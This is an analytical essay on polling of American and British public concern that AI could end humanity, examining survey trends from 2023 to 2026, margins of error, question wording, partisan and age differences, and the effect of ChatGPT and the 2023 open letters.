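After feedback on social media and from journalists, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens within days. It moved the question about the leaders' letter later in the poll, asked first about humanity ending from any cause, and placed AI alongside eight other possible causes. It also let respondents say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and 10% did. As in the first poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned.

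YouGov made several changes at once, so some may have raised the figure while others lowered it. Still, the identical result makes it less likely that the first poll's lead-in produced the 46%.

Answers to the second poll were also inconsistent. Only 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone with the specific concern should also have the general one. AI researchers' answers about losing control of AI were inconsistent in the same way.

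This American series has no polls from before ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether concern about extinction rose along with concern about AI in daily life. Concern about extinction may already have been at a peak in the first poll.

The share concerned was somewhat lower by November 2023, at 43% (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). A year later it was 36%, according to Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which reports YouGov's late-2024 survey. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37% in March to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% at the start of April. The figure may have risen again since, because YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* describes growing worry among liberals.

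The share of respondents who were "very concerned" has been fairly stable, at 19% in early April 2023, 18% that November, 16% in June 2025 and 18% in April 2026. The share who were "not at all concerned" changed more, falling from 23% in November 2023 to 16% in April 2026, which is too large a drop to put down to chance. Over the same period, the share who were not sure rose from 11% to 18%. Outright dismissal of the risk therefore seems to have become less common, even though total concern was only two points higher.

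Part of that shift may come from where the question appeared. YouGov published it on its own in November 2023, but in 2026 it was the thirtieth published question in a long survey, and tired respondents may be more likely to say they aren't sure.

### Could the fall and recovery be chance?

Chance alone would rarely produce a rise as large as the one from 36% in late 2024 to 43% in June 2025. For a random sample, the standard error of a percentage is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. This gives 1.44 points for 36% of 1,110 people and 1.48 points for 43% of 1,112. The standard error of the difference is √(1.44² + 1.48²), or about 2.1 points, and the seven-point rise is more than three times that.

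This calculation understates the standard error because it counts every respondent equally. Weighting makes the result depend more on some answers than on others, which adds noise. A common approximation is to multiply the standard error by √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights, scaled to average one.

YouGov reports a standard deviation of 0.809 for the April 2026 survey, so the multiplier is √(1 + 0.809²), or 1.29. This raises the margin of error from 3.0 points unweighted to 3.8, which matches the figure YouGov published.

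If the weights varied as much in the earlier surveys, the standard error of the seven-point rise grows from 2.1 to about 2.7 points, and its 95% margin of error is 5.2 points. If opinion had not changed, a difference of at least seven points in either direction would appear in about one in a hundred such comparisons. The published percentages are rounded, so the rise before rounding could be as small as six points, still more than the margin of error.

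The same method gives these margins for other pairs of surveys:

| Comparison | Change in share concerned | 95% margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 to November 2023 | −3 points | 2.9 points |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 points | 4.6 points |
| Late 2024 to June 2025 | +7 points | 5.2 points |
| June 2025 to April 2026 | +2 points | 5.3 points |
| Early April 2023 to April 2026 | −1 point | 3.9 points |

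The fall in concern to late 2024 and the recovery by June 2025 both look real. The first small drop is borderline because rounding could account for it, and the last two changes could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, Americans were about as concerned about extinction in April 2026 as they had been three years earlier.

Comparing the lowest reading with a later, higher one can exaggerate the evidence for a rise, because the lowest point in any series is partly due to chance. But the March 2025 result was almost as low, so the average of these two readings can be compared with the average of the two that followed. If the March 2025 survey was about as large as the others, the rise is 7.5 points, with a margin of error under four.

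More seriously, these formulas assume random samples, but YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel that anyone can join. Roser (2026) left all such polls out of *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* because of the errors they can produce. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did.

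This is a good reason to distrust the exact level of YouGov's figures. Like the effects of wording, it casts less doubt on the trend, which would be wrong only if the bias had changed, for instance because more anxious people had joined.

YouGov's results on jobs are evidence against that. YouGov reports that the share of American workers concerned about AI leading to the loss of their job or cuts to their hours or pay was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. It was 36% in April 2026. If the panel had simply come to include more anxious people, this share should have risen too.

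Concern may have dipped in late 2024, however. Nanji reports that 72% of respondents to a survey from that time were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours. If all the respondents were workers, at most 28% were concerned, which would suggest that the sample was unusually relaxed or that people were briefly calmer about AI in general.

### Why the two American series look different

The simplest explanation for the difference between the Pew and YouGov series is that their questions cover different things. Pew's is about AI in daily life, and few people seem to think of extinction when AI comes up. In Britain, YouGov (2023) found that only 17% first thought of AI's apocalyptic potential, compared with 52% who first thought of everyday matters such as jobs and society. People can therefore stop worrying about extinction while remaining just as unhappy about everyday uses of AI, such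 as chatbots in schools.

The answer options also differ. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. If someone's concern falls from eight out of ten to six while their excitement stays at three, they are still more concerned than excited, so their answer to Pew doesn't change. On YouGov's scale, the same person might move from "somewhat concerned" to "not very concerned" and no longer be counted as concerned.

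The difference in subject cannot be the full explanation, though, because YouGov's respondents were becoming more negative about AI in general at the same time. The share who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. From March to June, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and concern about dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity rose by similar amounts.

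By April 2026 these figures had barely changed, with 46% expecting negative effects on society and 63% very concerned about deepfakes. The recovery in extinction concern therefore looks like part of a broader change of mood, not the result of arguments about extinction persuading many people.

Although opinion became more negative on some other subjects, the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. It then rose to 41% in April 2026.

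Timing may explain much of the remaining difference. Pew has asked its question about once a year, and YouGov's two low readings, from late 2024 and March 2025, both fall between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2025. YouGov's figure had recovered by June 2025, when the two pollsters ran surveys within weeks of each other. If Pew had run a survey in the winter of 2024–25, it might have found a dip too. Nobody can tell from the published readings, and a chart that joins Pew's yearly points with a straight line would hide any dip between them.

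A third pollster, Gallup, offers some support for the idea that Americans relaxed about AI for a while. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes in its annual survey with Bentley University improved for two years and then cooled in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in 2026 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before.

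Gallup recruits its panel randomly, so an easing of worry after 2023 isn't limited to opt-in polls. Gallup's and YouGov's results follow roughly the same pattern, but their turning points differ, since YouGov's respondents had already become more negative by June 2025.

### Britain

Only the British series covers views on extinction both before and after ChatGPT's release. YouGov asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, then to 17% about 15 months later. Even if each survey had only 1,000 respondents, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about four points after weighting.

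AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose over those 15 months, but it was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

The question measures how AI compares with other dangers, not how likely people think any of them is. About one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetime, roughly the same share as the year before. A 10-point rise in the share who name AI therefore doesn't mean Britons became more pessimistic about humanity's survival. Many may have thought extinction just as unlikely as before and added AI to the ways it could happen.

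YouGov also asked whether the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of the increase came before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone was adding AI to their list of likely causes of extinction.

AI researchers' support for prioritising safety research also grew between 2016 and 2022, but it levelled off in 2023, while British support for contingency plans kept rising. The two questions are too different to compare levels of support, but the timing suggests that ChatGPT's first year changed the public's view of precautions more than it changed researchers' views.

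Extinction doesn't seem to have become more prominent in how Britons thought about AI over the summer of 2023. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* came out that autumn, in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit and amid new alarming headlines. It found that 18% thought first of risks to humanity's survival, compared with 17% earlier in the year.

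In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described public worry as rising again. That month YouGov also asked a new question about extinction. In *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), respondents say whether AI ending all human life is a realistic or an unrealistic prospect. The answers cannot extend the series that went from 5% to 17%, because someone could call the prospect realistic and still leave AI out of their top three causes of extinction.

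### How far the level depends on the wording

The changes in these series are much smaller than the differences caused by question wording. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and the polling firm Ipsos. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive.

The share of respondents who gave the positive answer varied widely, however. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and only 9% of respondents to each survey chose the positive one. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34% chose good while 55% chose harm. Switching from Pew's question to Quinnipiac's would make enthusiasm for AI appear to have nearly quadrupled.

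In Pew's poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, more than five times the share who were more excited than concerned. But more than a third felt both equally. Reporting only the ratio would exaggerate how widespread mainly negative views were, since almost half the public did not say they were more concerned than excited.

Fewer people hold strong opinions about AI than negative ones. In the Ipsos survey, 17% of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good", while most held milder views.

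Questions about catastrophe vary just as much:

| Question | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | British adults, December 2025 | 75% |
| Concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival" | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| Concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | 45% |
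| Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | Americans, February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Chose robots or AI from a list as one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | British adults, 2023 | 17% |
| Named AI, without a list, as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | British adults, published 2024 | 9% |

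The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and is 28 points above YouGov's figure from about six months earlier. Opinion may have changed in that time, but the wording of the questions also matters. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" humanity's survival, which includes a danger that humanity escapes. YouGov asked about AI that "will cause" the end of the human race, and a respondent could easily be concerned about the first possibility but not the second.

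YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it. Leaving those people out would raise the share concerned to about 54%, so this option explains only part of the gap. The rest could come from the wording, the difference between telephone interviews and a web survey, the opt-in panel or a real change in opinion. The two polls alone are not enough to tell which.

Roser concludes from the 73% that most Americans see a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This is a fair reading if "a risk" can mean a very small one.

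In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, the result for "a technology" was four points lower than the one for AI, though it should be at least as high because AI is a technology. The samples are small enough for chance to explain the gap, but there is no sign that more people were concerned when asked the broader question. This fits the pattern from 2023, when more people could be worried about a named cause of extinction than about extinction in general.

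Concern is also much more common than the belief that extinction is likely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In YouGov's poll two months earlier, the share of Americans concerned about this was well over 1.5 times as large.

The British figures have an even wider range. YouGov found 75% concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, but only 17% chose AI in the 2023 list question, which forces people to compare dangers. The figure was only 9% when Rethink Priorities asked without a list. Because the questions differed, these results don't show that British concern fell after 2023 and then rose.

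Asking people for a number adds another complication, because the median and the most common answer can differ widely. In earlier American research that Rethink Priorities describes, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A pollster could truthfully report either that the typical American sees a substantial risk or that more Americans choose a tiny probability than any other.

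Joining results from different pollsters can easily create a false trend. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while Jain's figure from 2026 was 27%. The 17-point gap doesn't show that perceived risk fell, because the two polls sampled different populations and worded their questions differently. YouGov's own repeated question about concern moved by only one point over the same three years.

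## Which parts of the public moved, and how much priority they give the risk

In both August 2023 and June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but the age makeup of that group changed. Between the two dates, that share rose by 13 percentage points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. On the narrower question of whether AI will end humanity, people differ most clearly by their politics.

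### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to attribute to chance. A YouGov survey of 1,100 people typically includes about 300 from a given party, and a group that size has a margin of error of around seven points after weighting. The margin for a change between two such groups is about ten points.

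A shift of that size can still be hard to see in a national total. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their 19-point rise adds less than five points to the national figure, about as much as that figure can differ by chance between two ordinary polls. Any fall among moderates would make the national increase smaller.

It is unclear whether YouGov conducted its interviews before or after 8 September 2026. On that day, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026), the researcher David Coxon warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction, shortly after resigning from Anthropic in protest. If the interviews came afterwards, the rise combines three years of change with the effect of a few days of alarming news.

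Surveys from earlier in 2026 show a smaller political gap, or none. In February and March, YouGov found 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. When YouGov asked about AI specifically a few weeks later, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 38% of independents were concerned, partly because 22% were not sure. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 59% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 49% of independents were concerned.

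This doesn't prove that liberals became more worried between April and September, because many Democrats don't call themselves liberal. If half of Democrats called themselves liberal in April, and 61% of that half were already concerned, then only 43% of the other half would have to be concerned to produce the Democratic average of 52%. The parties clearly differed by 18–21 September, when YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". However, that question was about AI's risks in general.

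### Republicans used to be the worried party

Republicans and Democrats have moved closer together in their concern about AI in daily life. In both 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew (2025). Mahoning Matters puts the Democratic figure for 2023 at 46%, so the Republican figure must have been around 60%. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults and found 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned than excited. Since 2023, Republican concern had fallen by about ten points and Democratic concern had risen by five, while the share of all adults who were more concerned slipped from 52% to 50%.

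Pew found convergence and YouGov divergence, but in both series the left became more worried relative to the right, by similar amounts. Between 2023 and 2025, Democrats went from 15 points below Republicans to one point above them in Pew's data, a swing of 16 points. In YouGov's, liberals went from three points below conservatives to 17 above, a swing of 20. Pew's gap closed because Republicans had started out much more worried, whereas YouGov's question about extinction had started with almost no gap, so a similar shift opened one. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on another YouGov survey, also shows a small gap, with 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans saying that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence.

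People may judge AI partly by who is in charge of it, and Republicans regained the White House in January 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In June and July 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while the parties were much closer on whether AI's impact on the country would be negative (41% and 36%). But Democrats may favour regulation more whoever is president, and none of these surveys tests the explanation directly.

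A person's politics also poorly predicts how concerned they are about AI. Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies, found no statistically significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI among 403 people. Its statistical model, based on demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

That result is compatible with a real gap between liberals and conservatives. If the two groups were the same size, with 61% of one and 44% of the other concerned, group membership would explain only about 3% of the variation in answers, and the rest would be disagreement within each group.

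### Young adults caught up

The table shows the share of each age group in Pew Research Center's series who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
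| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

All four age groups became more concerned in the months after ChatGPT's release. Concern then levelled off or fell among people over 30, while among those under 30 it paused in 2024 and then rose again. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 19 points in 2023 to four in 2026. The decline among people aged 50 to 64 continued through three surveys in a row, so it is probably not a chance result.

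Each survey drew a new sample of under-30s, and the people in that age group changed between surveys. People who turned 18 after the 2023 survey made up roughly a quarter of the group in 2026. If the rest had stayed at 42% more concerned than excited, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the total to 55%. Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds.

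The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase of any age group. But they were no more likely than older groups to be concerned about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 43% of under-30s were concerned, compared with 43% to 48% in the older groups. Only 8% of under-30s were "not at all concerned", compared with 17% to 20% in the older groups, though 22% of under-30s weren't sure.

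General unease and fear of extinction differ even more among people who use AI a lot. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey from summer 2026, heavy users were the least likely to expect AI's overall impact to be negative, at 29% compared with 54% of non-users. The three years between the surveys may explain part of this contrast, since frequent users in early 2023 were unusually keen followers of the technology.

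### Concern without priority

People can be concerned about many things at once, but they must choose when asked about their priorities. Jain's poll for the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, asked the same 3,008 registered voters both kinds of question. While 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

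| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues (2 ÷ 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Given rounding and sampling error, there is no clear difference between the groups, so expecting extinction seems to have been almost unrelated to treating AI as a leading issue. Most voters who put AI in their top two did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other concerns, such as jobs.

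The priority question measures what people want politicians to deal with first, so voters who think AI could end humanity may care about that danger without choosing it as one of their two priorities. The poll's headline that they don't care goes too far. AI could be third on someone's list. Voters may also keep their two choices for issues on which candidates disagree, or for problems they already have, such as rent or medical bills.

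Gizmodo describes polling from spring 2026 in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. The same polling found widespread anger about prices and corporations, so the rise may have little to do with fear of extinction.

Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular but didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The Argument's poll gives a small hint of the same pattern, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

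### What people name without a list

Asking people to name dangers, without mentioning a particular risk, also shows how much that risk is on their minds. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to type in three likely causes of human extinction. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. An estimated 9% named AI, compared with about 17% who had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. In response to similar open questions the Existential Risk Observatory had asked earlier, about 7% named AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

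The effect of the list is probably larger than the drop from 17% to 9%. Nearly everyone in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average, so most causes should have scored higher in the open survey. Climate change rose from 38% to 58%, pandemics from 29% to 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events from 20% to 25%. If AI had risen in the same proportion as these, it would have reached between 21% and 26%.

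Rethink Priorities suggests two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly, a fear that seeing it on a pollster's list removes.

Limiting people to three answers can also create misleading differences between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto hadn't raised the subject. They were also much less likely to name climate change, which may have left them with an answer to spare. The 9% figure is now old, and in September 2026 YouGov described Britons as increasingly worried about AI, so an open question might produce a higher figure today.

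### Weakly held, or sincere but helpless?

Many people say they fear extinction from AI but rarely bring it up and seldom rank it highly, perhaps because they don't hold the fear very firmly. A respondent who has never thought about the risk still has to choose an answer, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy one. When YouGov gave Americans a list of nine threats in April 2023, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. One in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Some of the 44% were probably agreeing with whatever threat the pollster named.

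Alternatively, people may mean what they say but see nothing they can do about it. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, takes the warnings seriously and describes Londoners going about their day as if the threat did not exist, because it is too big to face. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes how Molly Kinder, a mother, read the September warnings on her way home from the school run and stopped in the street. Stories like hers show that some people are sincerely frightened, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

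In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February–March 2026 to 61% in June–July. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. This fits the idea that people who are uneasy about AI make demands only once they have something specific to oppose. It is weak evidence of concern about extinction, though, because people may also oppose a data centre over electricity bills or noise.

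Asking the same people twice would help show which account is closer to the truth, since people who make up an answer on the spot will often give a different one next time. 1,241 people answered both of Annenberg's surveys. Their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Those answers were almost as stable as their reports of how often they used AI, at 0.66, so general opinions about AI are not purely random.

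The figure somewhat overstates how stable public opinion is, because it covers only 1,089 people and apparently leaves out those who were unsure in either survey. More importantly, Annenberg had no question about extinction, and opinions on that could be much less stable. A person could also hold the same opinion throughout and never act on it.

A more direct test would ask voters who think extinction likely but don't rank AI highly whether they believe anything can be done. Researchers could then tell a random half of them about a credible safety law with a real chance of passing. If these voters rank AI low because they feel helpless, those who read about the law should rank it higher. If their fear is shallow, the description should make little difference, and few should be willing to pay higher prices or give up useful AI tools to lower the risk.

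## How ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings moved each group

Most of the rise in American unease about AI came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before that period began. The release of GPT-4, two widely publicised open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google all came during it. The poll dates rule out some of these events as causes of particular results, but they can't separate the effects of the others. In the same months, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, became far more worried about it, while the median AI researcher's estimate of the risk stayed the same.

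### What the two open letters asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, in mid-March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, responded with a letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March but reached the news about a week later. The institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to force them to stop if they did not do so quickly.

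The institute warned of propaganda, the automation of "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", machines that might one day replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter.

About 1,100 technologists and researchers signed the open letter at first, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Bengio signed too, but few people at the leading AI companies did. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute later began to verify names.

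Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter calling for an AI pause came from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that AI's harms already exist and come from what people and corporations do. Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

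The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 was much shorter. In one 22-word sentence, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept it brief so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign.

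More than 350 people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so the leading companies were well represented this time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta was the one exception, as its leaders had not signed. LeCun was among those who did not sign.

### Which events the polls rule out

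Pew Research Center ran a survey in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* reports that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as a year earlier. The release did not change opinion immediately, but it may have done so later, since many people had probably not yet tried the chatbot or heard much about it.

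In January 2023, before GPT-4 and both letters, Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015. Monmouth interviewed 805 people in 2023, and if its 2015 sample was about as large, chance would rarely produce a change of more than five points before weighting. The letters came too late to cause this rise, which could have happened at any time since 2015. ChatGPT may have contributed, because 60% of respondents had already heard of products like it, as Stein-Perlman (2023) notes in *The public supports regulating AI for safety*.

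In a YouGov (2023) poll on 3 April, 46% of respondents were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The poll came four weeks before Hinton's departure became public and eight weeks before the extinction statement, so neither event can explain their concern.

The pause letter might explain this result. It had been in the news for only a few days, and YouGov had described it to every respondent in the previous question. That description probably wasn't the cause, because YouGov got the identical result a week later without bringing up the letter first. The letter itself could still have been the cause, since respondents had had another week to read about it elsewhere.

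Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,415 Americans between 9 and 15 May, after Hinton had left Google. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. The Center for AI Safety cited this figure as a sign of "growing public sentiment" in the press release for its statement on AI risk, though a single poll cannot show a trend. The poll was taken before the statement came out, so the statement cannot have influenced the result.

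| Date | Event | American poll result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 12–18 December 2022 | | Pew: 38% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life |
| January 2023 | | Monmouth: 55% worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 and the pause letter | |
| 3 April and 7–11 April 2023 | | YouGov: 46% concerned that AI will end the human race (both polls) |
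| April 2023 | | Rethink Priorities: 22% think extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years |
| Early May 2023 | Hinton announces his departure from Google | |
| 9–15 May 2023 | | Reuters/Ipsos: 61% think AI poses risks to humanity |
| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | | Pew: 52% more concerned than excited |
| 20 November 2023 | | YouGov: 43% concerned that AI will end the human race |

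Only the Pew and YouGov questions appear more than once in the table, so only they can show a change. The repeated YouGov question provides a modest test of the extinction statement's effect. If the statement had lastingly increased public worry about extinction, the November figure from YouGov (2023) should have been higher than the April one, but it was three points lower. This comparison can't rule out a brief rise in June, because YouGov published no figure for that month.

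### Rethink Priorities' check on the April result

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar set of questions, partly to test whether YouGov's results depended on how its questions were worded. It recruited them through Prolific, an online pool of survey participants that is not representative of the country. To correct for this, it modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, income, education and party, then used the model to estimate how a population with the country's actual mix of those traits would answer.

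Rethink Priorities objected that YouGov's question was ambiguous. Someone who is "very concerned" about the possibility of extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they worry about it often. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately how likely people thought extinction was and how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects.

About 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more about negative effects of any kind from AI, while the rest worried a little or not at all. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which ranked last of the five named causes.

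These results make the 46% look much less dramatic. A few weeks after the pause letter, nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about extinction when a pollster asked, but most were not thinking much about AI day to day. Rethink Priorities also considered whether people were hiding their fears to avoid looking unhinged. It asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been holding back, or they may just have overestimated how worried others were.

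Rethink Priorities did not ask these questions before the letter, so its poll cannot show whether worry had recently risen. Another of its questions comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, because Monmouth had asked a very similar one in January. Monmouth found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and Rethink Priorities found 70% in April.

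The 15-point difference may not be due to GPT-4 and the letter, because differences between pollsters can be just as large. A Harris-MITRE poll with different wording had already found 82% in favour of government regulation in November 2022. When pollsters asked whether AI would do more good than harm, the share of optimists was 9% in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities' three months later, a gap too large to be explained by a change in opinion alone. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines.

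YouGov's second April poll tested whether the letter persuaded people by randomly giving each respondent one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was 57% among those whose question didn't mention the letter, 61% among those who read about the technology leaders' fears, and 60% among those who also read the critics' reply. With only about 330 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of seven points, but a much larger effect is unlikely. However, many respondents may already have known about the letter, and supporting a pause is different from thinking extinction likely.

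Support for the same leaders' version fell from 69% in the first poll, just after the letter came out, to 61% about a week later. That drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Interest in the letter may already have been fading, but YouGov had also changed the question order and surveyed citizens instead of all adults.

### Using the product, hearing the news, hearing the warnings

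Given when the polls were taken, the main possible explanations for the increase in public concern during 2023 are people's use of chatbots, news coverage of AI in general, and warnings from experts.

YouGov's April finding that frequent users of AI tools were more afraid of extinction offers some support for the idea that using AI made people more worried. Users and non-users were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users were not just more anxious about everything. But age may explain much of the gap. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% against 30%), and about twice as likely to be concerned about human extinction from any cause. If young adults also used AI more, users would have looked more worried even if the tools had no effect on how worried people were.

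Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) is evidence against personal use as the main cause of growing wariness. Between 2021 and 2023, Americans became significantly more wary of AI's impact on everyday life, but their reported knowledge of AI and daily interactions with it did not change. But those interactions could include things such as spam filters and shopping recommendations, so a few memorable conversations with ChatGPT might not have affected the results.

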